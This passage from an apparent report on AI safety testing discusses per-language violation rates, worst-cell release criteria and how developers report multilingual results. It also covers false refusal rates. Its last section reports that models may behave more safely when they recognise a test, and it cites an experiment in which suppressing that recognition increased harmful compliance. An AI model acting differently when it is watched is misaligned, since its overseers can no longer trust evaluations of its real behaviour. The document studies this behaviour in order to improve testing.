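| Violation rate before | 8% | 40% |
| Violation rate after | 2% | 10% |
| Harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests, after | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds, after | 33% | 88% |

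Swahili improved more in absolute terms, with a drop of 30 points compared with six, but its users are still five times as likely to get a harmful answer to a harmful request. Teams should report the remaining rates along with the reductions.

None of these rates estimates how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because testers write prompts to make the model fail and keep the ones that work. OpenAI built its main safety tests for Astra around difficult conversations in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal answers, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use.

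To estimate how often harmful answers occur in ordinary use, a team needs a random sample of real conversations in each language, with users' privacy protected. Harm may be so rare that even a large sample misses it. If one Swahili conversation in 10,000 ends in a harmful answer, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Adversarial prompts are therefore better for comparing versions of a model, and monitoring after launch is better for finding out how many people a failure affects.

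### Criteria for release

An average violation rate can look low while one combination of language and input type remains dangerous. If 39 of 40 combinations have a violation rate of 1% and the last has 40%, the average is just under 2%. An average also hid a weak harm area in tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Section 8*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, reports that 97.84% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmless. But on requests about illegal and controlled substances, the model failed more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

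Release criteria should therefore apply to the worst cell as well as the average, and the team should set them before it sees the results. This is one possible set, with thresholds that a team should adapt to its product:

| Measure | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Average violation rate on fresh prompts | No more than 2% |
| Violation rate in every tested cell | Upper bound below 5%, for example no failures in 59 prompts or one in 93 |
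| Violation rate in cells with the most severe harms | Upper bound of about 1%, for example no failures in 300 prompts |
| False refusal rate in every language | No more than 10%, and no more than 5 points above English |
| Change since the previous version | No decline that persists on new prompts |
| Untested cells | Listed by name and never counted as passes |

With hundreds of cells, some will miss these criteria by chance. A cell with a true violation rate of only 0.5% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 59 prompts. The highest observed rate is also usually an overestimate. If 40 combinations all have a true rate of 2% and each gets 50 prompts, there is about an even chance that at least one will show a rate of 8% or more. A cell that misses its criterion should get a larger test with new prompts before developers try to repair it.

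The main objection to a worst-cell rule is that it can penalize thorough testing, because a team that tests fifty languages has more chances to fail than one that tests five. The team therefore has to set the list of cells in advance and publish the untested ones. The rule could also let a failure in a rarely used combination delay the whole product. Usually the developer can leave out the part that failed and release the rest, for example by switching off voice mode in Swahili while keeping text. This takes a useful service away from Swahili speakers, so the developer should also set a date for another repair.

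For harms that attackers can cause in any language, leaving out a little-used feature is easier to justify than accepting its failure rate.

### What developers report by language and input type

Results published in 2026 often cover several languages without giving separate figures for each. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and combined the results into one figure. If each language had the same number of prompts, the 5.33% violation rate without a system prompt could come from rates of 2% in six languages and about 25% in the seventh.

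The 0.47% rate on claude.ai is much more reassuring. Even if every failure had occurred in the same language, that language's rate would be only 3.3%. The figure is less informative about individual harms within each language. Seven languages and 16 policy areas make 112 combinations, and if they were all the same size, a failure rate of 53% in one and zero in the others would produce the same average.

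According to the notes on Mythos Preview, differences between the same seven languages were minimal. But all seven are widely spoken, so the finding offers little evidence about languages such as Yoruba or Khmer.

Smaller updates can get less testing. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests in a shortened, English-only evaluation. But even harmless fine-tuning can change a model's safety in other languages, so an update that passes in English can still undo a repair in Thai. A small multilingual regression set would check for this with little extra testing.

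Microsoft's older results for Phi-3.5 show what readers gain from separate figures. These are the shares of malicious XSafety prompts that the two models refused, from *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*:

| Language | Phi-3.5-mini | Phi-3.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| French | 87.4% | 86.5% |
| German | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Japanese | 60.0% | 71.4% |
| Spanish | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| Average | 78.2% | 79.9% |

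The averages differ by less than two points, but the smaller model refused 11 points less often in Japanese and slightly more often in Chinese. A developer choosing between the two for a Japanese product would learn almost nothing from the average.

Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 also includes results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On StrongREJECT v2, Meta measured a violation rate of 51.0% for Gemini and 0.5% for its own model. Gemini had the lower false refusal rate on OR-Bench, at 2.5% compared with 4.8%. These are a competitor's measurements, and the summary doesn't separate them by language, though the report does so for some tests.

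OpenAI tested Astra on forbidden requests that combined text with a picture. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but worse on hate, though that decline wasn't statistically significant. Astra may still have gotten worse, because a small test can easily miss a real decline. Readers need the number of prompts and the confidence interval to judge how large a decline is possible. OpenAI's discussion of these tests doesn't mention languages either, so someone who wants to know about harmful pictures with Arabic text would have to ask the company or run the test.

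### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave more safely when it recognises a possible test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more often with harmful requests. Its violation rate could therefore be higher in ordinary use than in the tests.

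Old jailbreaks and stiffly translated prompts may be especially easy to recognise as tests. A team can make its prompts more realistic by basing them on real conversations, with personal details removed. OpenAI took a similar approach to coding, simulating Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users. A multilingual programme would also need conversations from speakers of each language.
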